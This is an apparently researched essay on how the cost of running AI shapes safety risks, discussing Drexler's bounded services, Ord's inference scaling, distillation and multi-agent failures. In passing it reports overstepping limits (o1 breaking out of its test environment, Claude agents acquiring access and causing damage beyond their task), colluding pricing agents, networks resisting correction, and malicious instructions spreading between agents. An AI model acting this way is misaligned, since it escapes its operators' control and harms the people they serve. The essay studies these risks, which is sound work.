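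- machine fraction = computation needed to do the task at human speed ÷ 1 PFLOP/s
- brain fraction = brain activity needed for the task ÷ activity of the whole brain

Dividing the brain fraction by the machine fraction gives the machine's capacity in brains.

For speech recognition he uses Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that was about as accurate as people at transcribing English and Mandarin. It takes about 10^9 FLOP per second to keep up with one speaker, which is a millionth of the machine. The parts of the cortex that deal with sound and meaning probably make up more than 1% of the brain. Drexler supposes that transcription alone would need a tenth of that 1%, or a thousandth of the brain. The machine's capacity is then:

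10^-3 ÷ 10^-6 = 1,000 brains

The machine could transcribe a million conversations at once, while a brain that did nothing else could follow only a thousand. Drexler repeats the calculation for two other tasks, using image and translation systems from Google.

| Task | FLOP per second | Machine fraction | Assumed brain fraction | Capacity in brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing one speaker | 10^9 | 10^-6 | 10^-3 | 1,000 |
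| Classifying 10 images a second | 10^10 | 10^-5 | 10^-3 | 100 |
| Translating one sentence a second | 10^11 | 10^-4 | 10^-2 | 100 |

As a cross-check, Drexler cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared robot vision with the human retina and scaled the result up to the size of the brain. Moravec's figures give a capacity of about 10 brains. Drexler thinks the right number is over 100, because most brain tissue is less active than a working retina, but he cautiously concludes that it is about 10 or more.

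The machine fractions come from published measurements, but the brain fractions are guesses. Drexler argues that even loose limits on them are enough. He thinks the early stages of vision could hardly take less than a thousandth of the brain's activity or more than a tenth, which would put the image result between 100 and 10,000 brains. The speech result would fall to one brain only if transcription needed just a millionth of the brain's activity.

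Estimates that start from the brain's structure give much lower numbers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's figures imply that the machine has a tenth of a brain's capacity. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's figures range from one brain down to a ten-millionth of one, depending on how much biological detail a simulation must reproduce. Drexler's method avoids that question, since a machine can do the brain's work without copying its cells. But it could include only tasks that machines already did well in 2017. If planning or scientific reasoning takes far more computation than those tasks do, relative to the share of the brain it uses, his method overstates the machine's capacity.

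Later models offer a partial test of Drexler's estimate of ten brains. An H100 performs about as many FLOP per second as his machine. If each copy of Kimi K2.6 needs 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, an H100 could run about ten copies at 30% of its peak, or fewer than two at 5%. Kimi can't do everything a person can, but it writes, programs and reasons, and Drexler's sample covered none of these. His estimate was therefore reasonable, at least for hardware that operators keep busy.

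That much capacity was already cheap in 2017. A $150,000 machine that runs nonstop for three years costs about $5.70 an hour before electricity. If its capacity equals that of ten brains, each brain's worth costs 57 cents an hour. With an H100 at $2 an hour, the cost per brain falls to 20 cents an hour.

### Whether cheap running favours services

Drexler says that developers can spread the cost of training over any number of running systems. If training costs T, the model performs M tasks in its lifetime and each task costs c to run, then:

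cost per task = T ÷ M + c

If training costs $100 million, it adds $100 to the cost of each task when spread over a million tasks, but only one cent when spread over 10 billion. In the second case, almost everything the provider spends on a task goes on running the model. Training can therefore be very expensive without making the finished system expensive to use. Drexler also points out that training needn't take long. At 1 PFLOP/s, the speech and image systems would train in about three hours and the translation system in about 12 days.

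The formula is the same whether the model is a service or an agent. If anything, spreading the training cost favours general models, because every kind of task a general model performs counts towards M, while each specialised model has its own training cost to recover. A small specialised model may still be cheaper overall because its c is lower, but that is a separate question about specialisation.

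Drexler's estimate of the brain's capacity also gives no reason to expect services in particular. He estimates that one PFLOP/s matches ten brains, or 10^14 FLOP/s per brain. Karnofsky's scenario of a hostile population of copies uses the same figure for the compute needed to run each copy. Cheap inference makes both that scenario and a future of bounded services affordable, so an argument for services has to rest on something else.

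Low prices may weaken the case for bounded systems. If one answer about code costs a tenth of a cent, an agent's run costs about $3.50 at the ratio Bai and colleagues measured. A tenfold fall in price would save $3.15 on the agent's run but almost nothing on the answer. As tokens get cheaper, customers therefore have less financial reason to prefer a system that answers once and stops.

Part of Drexler's safety argument also assumes that developers have reason to save computation. He expects them to optimize their systems until the components have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This works if developers penalize every wasted operation. But he estimates that computation is abundant, and buyers of reasoning models already pay for far more hidden reasoning than visible answer. Developers still want fast, accurate models, but cost alone won't lead them to train out every thought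 unrelated to the task.

### The argument that tools become agents

Karnofsky proposed a forerunner of Drexler's idea, "tool AI", in 2011. Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky thought a far more capable AI could work the same way. An agent would calculate the best action and carry it out, whereas a tool would calculate it and explain it to a person.

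The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, in which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that agents will both earn more and learn better than tools. People want to reach their destination, and directions are only a substitute for being taken there. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the system down. If a human accounts for half the time a trading program takes to decide, speeding up the rest can at most double the program's speed. In general, if people take a share h of the time, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/h.

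Removing people doesn't always make results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

The same reasoning applies to money, and cheap inference makes it stronger. By Epoch AI's 2025 figures, a six-minute check by an engineer costs $5 to $10, which can be more than the tokens for an hour-long software task cost. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the check accounts for most of the bill, and a company saves the most by dropping it.

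Drexler agrees that handing quick tactical decisions to AI will bring an advantage in markets and on battlefields. He thinks strategic decisions are different because speed matters less, mistakes do more harm and people have time to weigh advice. Ngo answers on Thinking Complete that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, a company has no reason to keep the executive. It would merge its narrow systems into one and might give that system an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler told Ngo that he considers this scenario dangerous, and more relevant than other threat models. A company could keep a person to approve the AI's decisions, but that person would be acting as a board of directors, with the AI as chief executive.

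Gwern's more ambitious claim is that a system that chooses its own data and experiments can learn more from less data, just as a medical trial can stop early once the result is clear. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by answering questions and taking no other action. Gwern concludes that the best agent will always be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

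Some of Gwern's evidence depends on a very broad idea of action. He counts attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives more weight to some words than others, as a kind of action inside the network. Drexler describes the same mechanism as a way of matching a request to a small service. A translation model that returns to an important word doesn't need goals beyond the sentence. Choosing experiments in the real world is closer to what people usually mean by agency, and Drexler would divide that work among separate services that select the data, design the networks and run the tests.

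Language models provide some evidence for each side. They acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting on anything, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the best learners must be agents. But developers then improved them by training them on tasks and rewarding success, as Gwern would expect. Gwern was also struck by how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could imitate agents after being trained only to predict text.

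Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that even an obedient planner might recommend that it be run as an agent. A user asks for the best plan that available resources allow, and the AI is one of those resources, so the most effective plan may use it that way. Dai raises a similar worry in a comment on Shah's summary. A service that plans a cure for cancer could stop after writing the plan, but the plan might still involve deceiving or killing people. Shah thinks people would find such a problem more easily in a written plan than inside an agent, though he admits he can't fully explain why. This protection also depends on someone reading the plan, and Gwern argues that companies will stop doing so.

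### Whether separate services could compete

Ngo accepts that services could replace people in most intellectual jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. He doubts that they would remain the best technology, because broad services are hard to make safe and narrow ones are hard to combine into something that competes with a single agent.

His example is writing the essay that makes this argument, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed as he wrote. He can't see how to divide that work between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. People also use mostly the same mental abilities for very different tasks. If many services need the same abilities, it would be more efficient to build those abilities once, in a single system that picks up new tasks quickly.

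Some overseer would also have to choose and combine services for each new task. Ngo thinks it would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to manage plans over long periods. An overseer with its own goal could use all the other services to pursue it. Drexler would presumably build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case the disagreement is again about how well such combinations perform.

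Alexander considers tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler agrees that an AI for such work would need broad knowledge and the ability to learn as it goes, but he would still call it a service. Alexander leaves open whether Drexler is right, and adds that if developers train such a system in simulated worlds, agents might be easier to produce than services.

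Shah makes the most direct objection, which is that in image recognition and language processing, a single network trained on the whole task had beaten systems engineers built from separate parts. He expected structured systems to come first, because they need less computation, and single systems to overtake them later. Drexler had asked why anyone would train one system to both converse and drive when researchers struggled to transfer skills even between similar video games. He expected specialisation to win, and pointed to mixtures of experts, whose parts specialise during training without anyone assigning them subjects.

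Shah and Drexler were both partly right. As Shah expected, developers trained single models that are good at a huge range of tasks. Many of those models are mixtures of experts, which save computation by dividing the labour. Kimi K2.6, for example, uses only about 3% of its parameters for each token. But this division takes place inside one model. Engineers can't remove an expert, test it as a chemistry service and sell it separately, so the model offers few of the safety benefits Drexler wanted from specialisation.

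### The forecast in 2026

In 2023, Drexler wrote that his general model of AI development still fitted well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but one general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services, though he didn't think it settled the matter. He also thought general agents had become easier to build than he had expected and that developers would probably build them.

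Much of the commercial side of Drexler's forecast has come true. Companies sell AI as a service and charge for each request. Developers improve their models centrally and release new versions, much as he described for cars. Developers also began using AI in AI research one task at a time, and by 2023 they were using language models to generate training data and judge other models' answers.

His forecast of what would provide the services has been much less accurate. Alexander explained the idea in 2019 by writing that nobody could ask a service for running presidential campaigns to design a rocket, any more than they could use Photoshop as a spreadsheet. In 2026 a customer can ask the same model for help with both the campaign and the rocket. A service is now often a general model with particular instructions, some extra training and limited permissions.

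Drexler was also wrong to expect little demand for general agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies make their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Customers are willing to pay for coding agents even though the agents use many tokens, which supports this claim.

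Most of these agents are still closer to Drexler's bounded products than to the agents he argued against. They work on an assigned task and usually stop when they finish. But a limited task turned out to be a weaker safeguard than he had hoped. The page cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The Claude models behind the 2026 break-ins also had a limited task. They had no plan to take power, which fits Drexler's view that bounded tasks don't produce unlimited ambitions. But they still acquired access and caused damage far outside the task, because doing so seemed to help them complete it.

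In 2023 Drexler expected harm to come mainly from careless, malicious or power-hungry people. He also warned that language models could act out the worst kind of agent if prompted to, regardless of what a rational system would do. He still recommends dividing work among AI systems with limited roles, and general models can fill those roles. But keeping them limited is now mostly the operator's choice, and as the price of inference falls, an agent's extra tokens cost less, so operators have less financial reason to limit them.

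## The view that the strongest AI will be expensive to run

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford, considers what happens if the best AI becomes more expensive to run as it improves. He starts from reports that models much larger than GPT-4 brought only modest gains, possibly because developers were running out of good text to train on. Developers turned to inference scaling, which means letting a model use more computation on each task. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's score on a hard mathematics test kept rising as it reasoned for longer.

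In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Ord compares training to an employee's education and inference to the time the employee spends on a job. An employer benefits from the education on every job but has to pay for the hours each time. If AI improves mainly by spending longer on each task, every task done to the higher standard costs more.

If each task took 100 times as much inference, the same chips could do only a hundredth as many tasks. The cluster of 100,000 chips that could run 3 million copies would do the work of 30,000 copies. Its operator could still run all 3 million, but each would take 100 times as long to finish anything. Even at the speeds Amodei expects, this slowdown would leave them no faster than people.

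The first human-level systems might also cost more than the people they could replace. In the interview, Ord imagines a level of ability that would take two more generations of larger models, each trained with 100 times as much computation as the last. If developers reached that level through inference instead, he says, each use would cost 10,000 times as much, so a system that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour.

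### How much training a longer answer can replace

In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, writing for Epoch AI, compared several ways of trading training for inference, such as having a model answer many times and keeping the best attempt. Ord takes from their work that ten times as much inference on a task helps about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's paper, turns this into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

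effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under the rule, for example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference should perform about as well as one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). This is a problem for laws that regulate models by their training computation.

Newer reasoning models fit the rule fairly well. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares how many tokens models need to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. About 14 times as much inference therefore made up for having only a tenth of the training compute, which is slightly better than the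 rule predicts.

According to Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*, trading more inference for less training often works over only a few orders of magnitude. Villalobos and Atkinson expected the trade to go much further when answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm. For example, a program can generate millions of candidate solutions if an automatic test can pick out one that works. In such cases, they thought a million times as much inference could replace a thousandfold increase in training. They suggested hacking and chip design as examples.

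For most other work, longer reasoning helps only if the model stays on the subject. Ord says that models become incoherent when developers make their reasoning ten times longer, unless further training teaches them to handle the length. Paying for a million times as much reasoning from an old model therefore wouldn't help without that training.

The rule also allows a check on Ord's 10,000-fold price difference. To match a model with 10,000 times as much training, a model would need 10^(4 ÷ 0.7), or about 500,000 times, as much inference. Developers usually increase a model's size and its training data by the same factor, so the model with more training would be 100 times larger and each of its tokens would cost 100 times as much. Using the smaller model with extra inference would therefore cost about 5,000 times as much as running the larger one, which is close to Ord's figure. But 500,000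 times as much inference is far beyond the range in which the exchange usually works, so developers probably couldn't gain two generations this way without better training too.

### Who has reason to pay for more inference

Whether extra inference is worth buying depends on how often people use the model. The appendix to the Forethought version estimates a model's lifetime computation, leaving out constants and later stages of training, as:

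total computation ≈ P × D + M × P × I

P is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, M the number of tasks the model performs and I the number of tokens it generates per task. For a model like GPT-4, Ord assumes 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per task. After 10 billion tasks, running the model has taken more total computation than training it did. The threshold is 30 billion tasks if one counts the extra work of adjusting the weights during training. Ord believes leading commercial models usually pass this point.

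When inference accounts for most of a model's total cost, using ten times as much inference per task raises that total almost tenfold. Ten times as much pre-training raises it only about threefold, because the model becomes about three times larger. For a single question, extra pre-training adds more to the total than extra inference does, because the model could write trillions of tokens before inference cost nearly as much as training. A company that serves the public therefore has good reason to limit how long its model thinks, but anyone who needs only a few excellent answers has good reason to let it think for much longer.

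### OpenAI's o3 and the ARC puzzles

The best-known example of expensive inference is OpenAI's o3 taking the ARC-AGI-1 test in December 2024. Each puzzle in the test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o had scored only 5%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) tested a preview version of o3 on 100 puzzles that the organizers had kept private. o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of about $26 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, at $4,560 per puzzle. People charge about $5 to solve one. With 1,024 attempts, o3 wrote 57 million tokens per puzzle, which Ord compares to the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, for problems he says his ten-year-old could solve in a couple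 of minutes. The extra inference solved about 12 more puzzles for about $450,000, or roughly $38,000 each.

ARC Prize had to estimate these costs by multiplying the number of tokens by the price of a similar model. It once used o1-pro's price, which put the expensive run at around $30,000 per task, and later switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different and much weaker version than the one it had demonstrated four months earlier. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* gives the released version's scores as 41% at low effort and 53% at medium.

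Similar scores soon cost far less. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% in December 2025 at about 1/390 of the preview's cost. By July 2026, *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) described two systems that cost less than a dollar per puzzle.

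| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | about $12 |
| July 2026 | Cheaper of the two systems | about 77% | $0.25 |
| July 2026 | More capable of the two systems | nearly 10 points higher | $0.62 |

The cost of matching o3's cheaper result fell about a hundredfold in 19 months, and the cost of roughly matching its expensive one fell about 7,000-fold. The second drop is so large partly because o3 used 1,024 attempts to gain 12 points, which was wasteful. The tests also followed slightly different rules.

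Some of the improvement may apply only to these puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) says that models had probably learned the format from public examples. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the test's colours, although the prompt had given it only the numbers and hadn't mentioned ARC. The price of solving a new kind of problem might not fall as fast.

The best scores were expensive again on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. ARC Prize found that a program by the company Poetiq, which has a model repeatedly check and revise its work, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports 72.9% at $39 per puzzle, though failed requests to OpenAI's servers probably inflated that cost. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 90.4%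 for a general model from Anthropic. On both tests, ordinary models later exceeded the scores that the costly methods had reached.

### A slower start, with some warning

If the first human-level systems cost more to run than people cost to employ, the danger from a large population of copies would come later. In Karnofsky's scenario, copies pay for further copies by taking people's jobs, which a copy that costs more than a person can't do. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, adds that the world might not have enough computers to run the copies an AI would need to take over.

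Researchers could use the delay to study the system before it became common. Ord suggests that even at $1 million an hour, someone might pay $6 million to show a superhuman AI to the United Nations General Assembly for six hours, so that governments could question it themselves. The length of the delay would depend on how expensive the system was at first and how fast its price fell:

years of warning = log(first price ÷ human wage) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

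Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls fivefold to tenfold each year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found about the same range. A system that costs $10,000 an hour would cost as little as a $100 hourly wage in two years at the faster rate, or in almost three at the slower one.

There was less warning than this on the ARC puzzles. The expensive o3 run cost about 900 times as much as a person, so if prices fell tenfold a year, it would have taken three years to match the human cost. Instead, a system with a similar score was cheaper than people within 19 months. Prices could also stop falling early, and Ord warns that a system might remain too expensive for almost every task until someone makes a fundamental advance.

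### Access for those who can pay

For a while, anyone with $20 a month could use the best AI system in the world. OpenAI then introduced a subscription at ten times the price for the version that used the most inference. Ord expects this gap to widen, though companies may not always want to sell the most expensive versions. If a tier costs ten times as much as the one below and has fewer than a tenth as many customers, it brings in less money.

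He worries most about uses that never reach the market. An AI company or its home government could give a model a million times the usual inference for one important job. This would take only as much computation as a million ordinary users, so it might not stand out in a large provider's total usage. Some people could then have superhuman advice years before anyone else, and Wiblin notes that they could use it to outmanoeuvre others and seize power. Outsiders would also lose much of the warning period because they wouldn't know what the system could do.

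Criminals and hostile states might need only a few good answers too. Ord's example is someone seeking information that would help them get chemical or biological weapons. High running costs would deter a thief who wanted to offer a stolen model to millions of users, but not necessarily one with a single valuable question. Extra inference helps most with problems where a program can check each attempt, so these would suit such attackers best. For instance, a program can test whether a piece of attack code opens a system.

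Expensive inference could make the AI industry less concentrated. A company with many customers can spread the cost of training across them and undercut smaller rivals. This advantage shrinks when most of the cost is in serving each customer, and Ord thinks smaller companies might then be able to compete. The profits might go to chipmakers instead.

In 2026, access to the most restricted models depended more on the developer's permission than on price. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* lists Claude Mythos 5 at $50 per million output tokens, only twice the price of Opus 5, but Anthropic offered it to a limited group of customers.

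### Turning expensive reasoning into a cheap model

Ord also describes the strongest reply to his argument. A company can use large amounts of inference while training a model and then teach the model to give the resulting answers directly, a step called distillation. The company then pays for the long reasoning once, instead of customers paying for it on every task.

The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It improved by repeating the same steps:

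1. DeepMind started with a network, M0, that had random weights. For any position, M0 estimated which moves a skilled player would choose and how likely the player was to win.
2. A search program looked ahead through possible moves, consulting M0 thousands of times. This is the amplification step. M0 with search played better than M0 alone but used far more computation.
3. Two copies of M0 with search played 25,000 games against each other.
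4. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the winners of the games. This is the distillation step. The new network, M1, played better than M0 without any search.
5. DeepMind added search to M1 and began again.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours it could beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, which Ord calculates was about 1,160 rounds. By then it had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players.

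Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Distillation had therefore turned an untrained network into an expert that was cheap to run. But the full system was rated 2,130 points higher. On the Elo scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the network alone would beat the full system about once in 200,000 games. Ord's argument therefore holds in part even in the best example against it, because superhuman play still needed search, which took much more inference.

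A developer could try the same with a language model by letting it reason at length, training a new model to reach the same answers without the reasoning, and repeating the process. Ord isn't sure this would work. Each round might need a larger model or take too long, and the gains might soon run out. Go also has rules that determine who won, but most questions outside mathematics and programming have no such check. In October 2025, Ord wrote that no AI company was yet known to have used the full cycle successfully on language models.

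He has also argued that reinforcement learning, the usual way of training reasoning models, is a poor substitute for inference. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from inference. Epoch AI replies that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the computation axis, and that better training methods have probably improved the returns on reinforcement learning since then.

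### How fast costly reasoning has become cheaper

A single round of distillation already works well for language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1, to generate long solutions to many problems, then trained existing models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on the correct ones. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on a mathematics test than a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning. Small models are apparently poor at discovering good ways of reasoning but can copy them from a larger model.

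Copying a model also takes little compute. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that distilling an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 622 hours on one chip, compared with an estimated 1.2 million hours to train an ordinary model of that size. Distillation is this fast only because somebody else has already paid to train the larger model being copied.

DeepSeek's small models still write out long chains of reasoning, so they are cheaper per token but don't need fewer tokens. Developers have separately reduced the number of tokens needed. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models that solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, which is equivalent to fivefold in a year. Better training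 and more efficient designs probably contributed to this drop, along with distillation.

Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do especially well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere, and that a model below some size may be unable to act as a capable general agent however it is trained. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (November 2026) finds that small models have improved rapidly and can take over a meaningful share of routine programming work, but can't replace the largest models on the hardest tasks.

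Epoch AI concludes that high inference costs are a mostly temporary burden. It also points out that Ord's estimates of agents' hourly costs covered only models that were the best available at release, so they couldn't show how cheap the same ability later became. Epoch AI and Ord can both be right, because the newest level of ability can be expensive every year even as last year's level becomes cheap. The people who can afford the newest level would then keep their lead.

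Distillation could also remove the warning that high prices would have given. If a company repeated the cycle of amplification and distillation before releasing anything, its first public model could be highly capable and cheap to run. Millions of copies could then appear at once, as in Karnofsky's scenario. Regulators in the European Union might not learn of this in advance because, according to Ord, the EU's AI rules require oversight only when a company puts a model on the market. He therefore recommends that companies disclose what their internal systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future.

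## The view that the danger lies in many cheap systems interacting

Drexler expected AI to come as many limited systems and thought this would make it easier to control. Other researchers share the forecast but argue that systems that are harmless individually can do serious damage together, or can take over so much of society's work that people lose their influence. These outcomes require cheap inference but not a system that plans to seize power.

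### General ability from a network of weaker agents

A group of agents might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task that people routinely do, before any single agent does. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent takes a request for a financial report and asks a second to find company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth analyses them in code, and the first writes up the results. None of the four could produce the report alone. With enough specialists, and a reliable way to find the right one, a network could do everything people routinely do.

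Tomašev and colleagues think the best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and a market in specialised agents develops. But a network forms only if calls between those agents are cheap too. If an agent divides its task among five others, and each of them does the same through four levels of delegation, the task takes 781 agent runs. At $3.50 each, a plausible price for a coding agent's run, the total is about $2,700. If runs were a hundred times cheaper, it would be about $27.

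Besides paying for tokens, a company has to pay to connect agents to its software and reorganize work around them. As long as that is expensive, the network of agents stays sparse. Shared standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which lets models use outside tools and data, reduce this cost. Tomašev and colleagues fear that if it fell almost to zero, networks would grow faster than anyone could make them safe.

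Developers mostly test models one at a time, so they could miss an ability that only a network of agents has. The ability might also appear suddenly, because a better program for assigning tasks could connect agents that were already in use. A network that capable could outcompete the rest of its market and use its resources to resist correction.

The paper is a forecast and reports no experiment. Its case for specialists is weaker now that one general model can attempt most kinds of request. Connecting copies of that model would add less to the range of tasks they can do than connecting specialists would, though the copies could still finish larger jobs by working on many parts at once.

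### How interactions between agents go wrong

Even agents with modest abilities can cause harm together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way, like two cars that each wait for the other to go. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate when they should, and may resort to threats. In collusion, agents that should compete, such as rival sellers, cooperate at their customers' expense.

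Cheap inference increases the number of dealings in which this can happen, because a company can afford an agent for a negotiation too small to justify a person's time. Hammond and colleagues expect buyers and sellers to form many new connections as cheap dealings between AI systems replace expensive ones between people. Price matters most in the forming of these connections. Mistakes and malicious instructions can then pass through them, often too quickly for staff to check.

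In a small experiment, GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles and answered the questions after every rewrite. The share it answered correctly fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average drop of about 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite. At $1 per million tokens, rewriting a 600-token page costs about a tenth of a cent, so a publisher would save little by skipping a rewrite.

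Hammond and colleagues also describe work by Gu and others, who showed that one doctored image could spread malicious instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of infected agents doubled at each step, it would reach a million in about 20 steps.

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested whether companies run by AI could keep a simple market stable. Five companies, all run by the same model, sold one product for 365 simulated days. Each started with 500 in cash and paid 1 for every item it stocked and 2 a day in overheads. The customers were simple programs that compared three companies' prices and bought from the cheapest. The researchers ran each version of the market three times.

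With Gemini 3 Flash in charge, companies undercut one another until they were selling at a loss, and 87% went bankrupt. With GPT-5.4, 67% went bankrupt, and prices were then about three and a half times the cost of the goods because so few sellers remained. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, every company stayed in business, and prices were just under twice the cost of the goods.

Karten and colleagues then told some companies to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. When all five Gemini companies had this instruction, bankruptcies fell to 7%. But when customers compared all five prices instead of three, more than 65% of companies failed with every model, even when all five had the instruction. If inference is cheap, a shopper's agent could make such comparisons across every seller for almost nothing. Training was more successful than the instruction. A model with only 9 billion parameters,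 trained on these markets, outperformed the much larger models.

Other experiments have produced the opposite problem. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading, describes a test in which GPT-4 agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. Small changes in the wording of their instructions moved prices up or down. In another test, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. It is therefore hard to predict from the market alone whether agents will ruin each other or overcharge everyone else.

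Real markets may behave differently from any of these. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that many such experiments have only two agents and fixed rules for how they interact, and few researchers have observed agents trading with one another in a live market.

### Failures that strike many systems at once

When inference is cheap, thousands of companies can build products on the same few base models, and a fault in one model can appear in every product that uses it. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal version of the idea to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring method can look best to each user and still leave society worse off than a variety of less accurate ones. If every employer screens applicants with the same program, a person it wrongly rejects can't get a job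 anywhere.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much safety comes from numbers. They study AI traders and separate each trade into a response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder. For N traders, the variance of the average remainder is:

(1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of one trader's remainder and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' remainders. If the traders are independent, ρ is zero and the remainders average out as N grows. If ρ is positive, the variance of the average remainder never falls below ρσ², however many traders there are.

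The correlation was measured by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. The variance for a single model was 0.021. A thousand independent models would have reduced it to about 0.00002, but a thousand models as similar as these would leave it near a floor of 0.010. More capable models were more alike, while models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different ones. The sample was small, with only 21 pairs of models.

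Ross and colleagues also ran simulated markets for 100 rounds, in which the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices followed the true value more closely. The AI traders' similar behaviour helped here because the information they agreed on was accurate.

The result reversed when every trader received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The researchers caused much of this failure by showing every trader the same false claims and telling it to act on them. Real traders use more varied sources, although a rumour in the news could reach most of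 them at once.

A market with many suppliers may not contain enough variety to prevent such failures, so changing suppliers may help less than expected. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents write 48 versions of one program, using 23 models and three programming languages. Many of the versions failed in the same places.

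This also weakens Drexler's proposal that AI systems should check one another. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when several agents share a blind spot, their agreement looks like confirmation. An operator who sees every check pass has no reason to look further.

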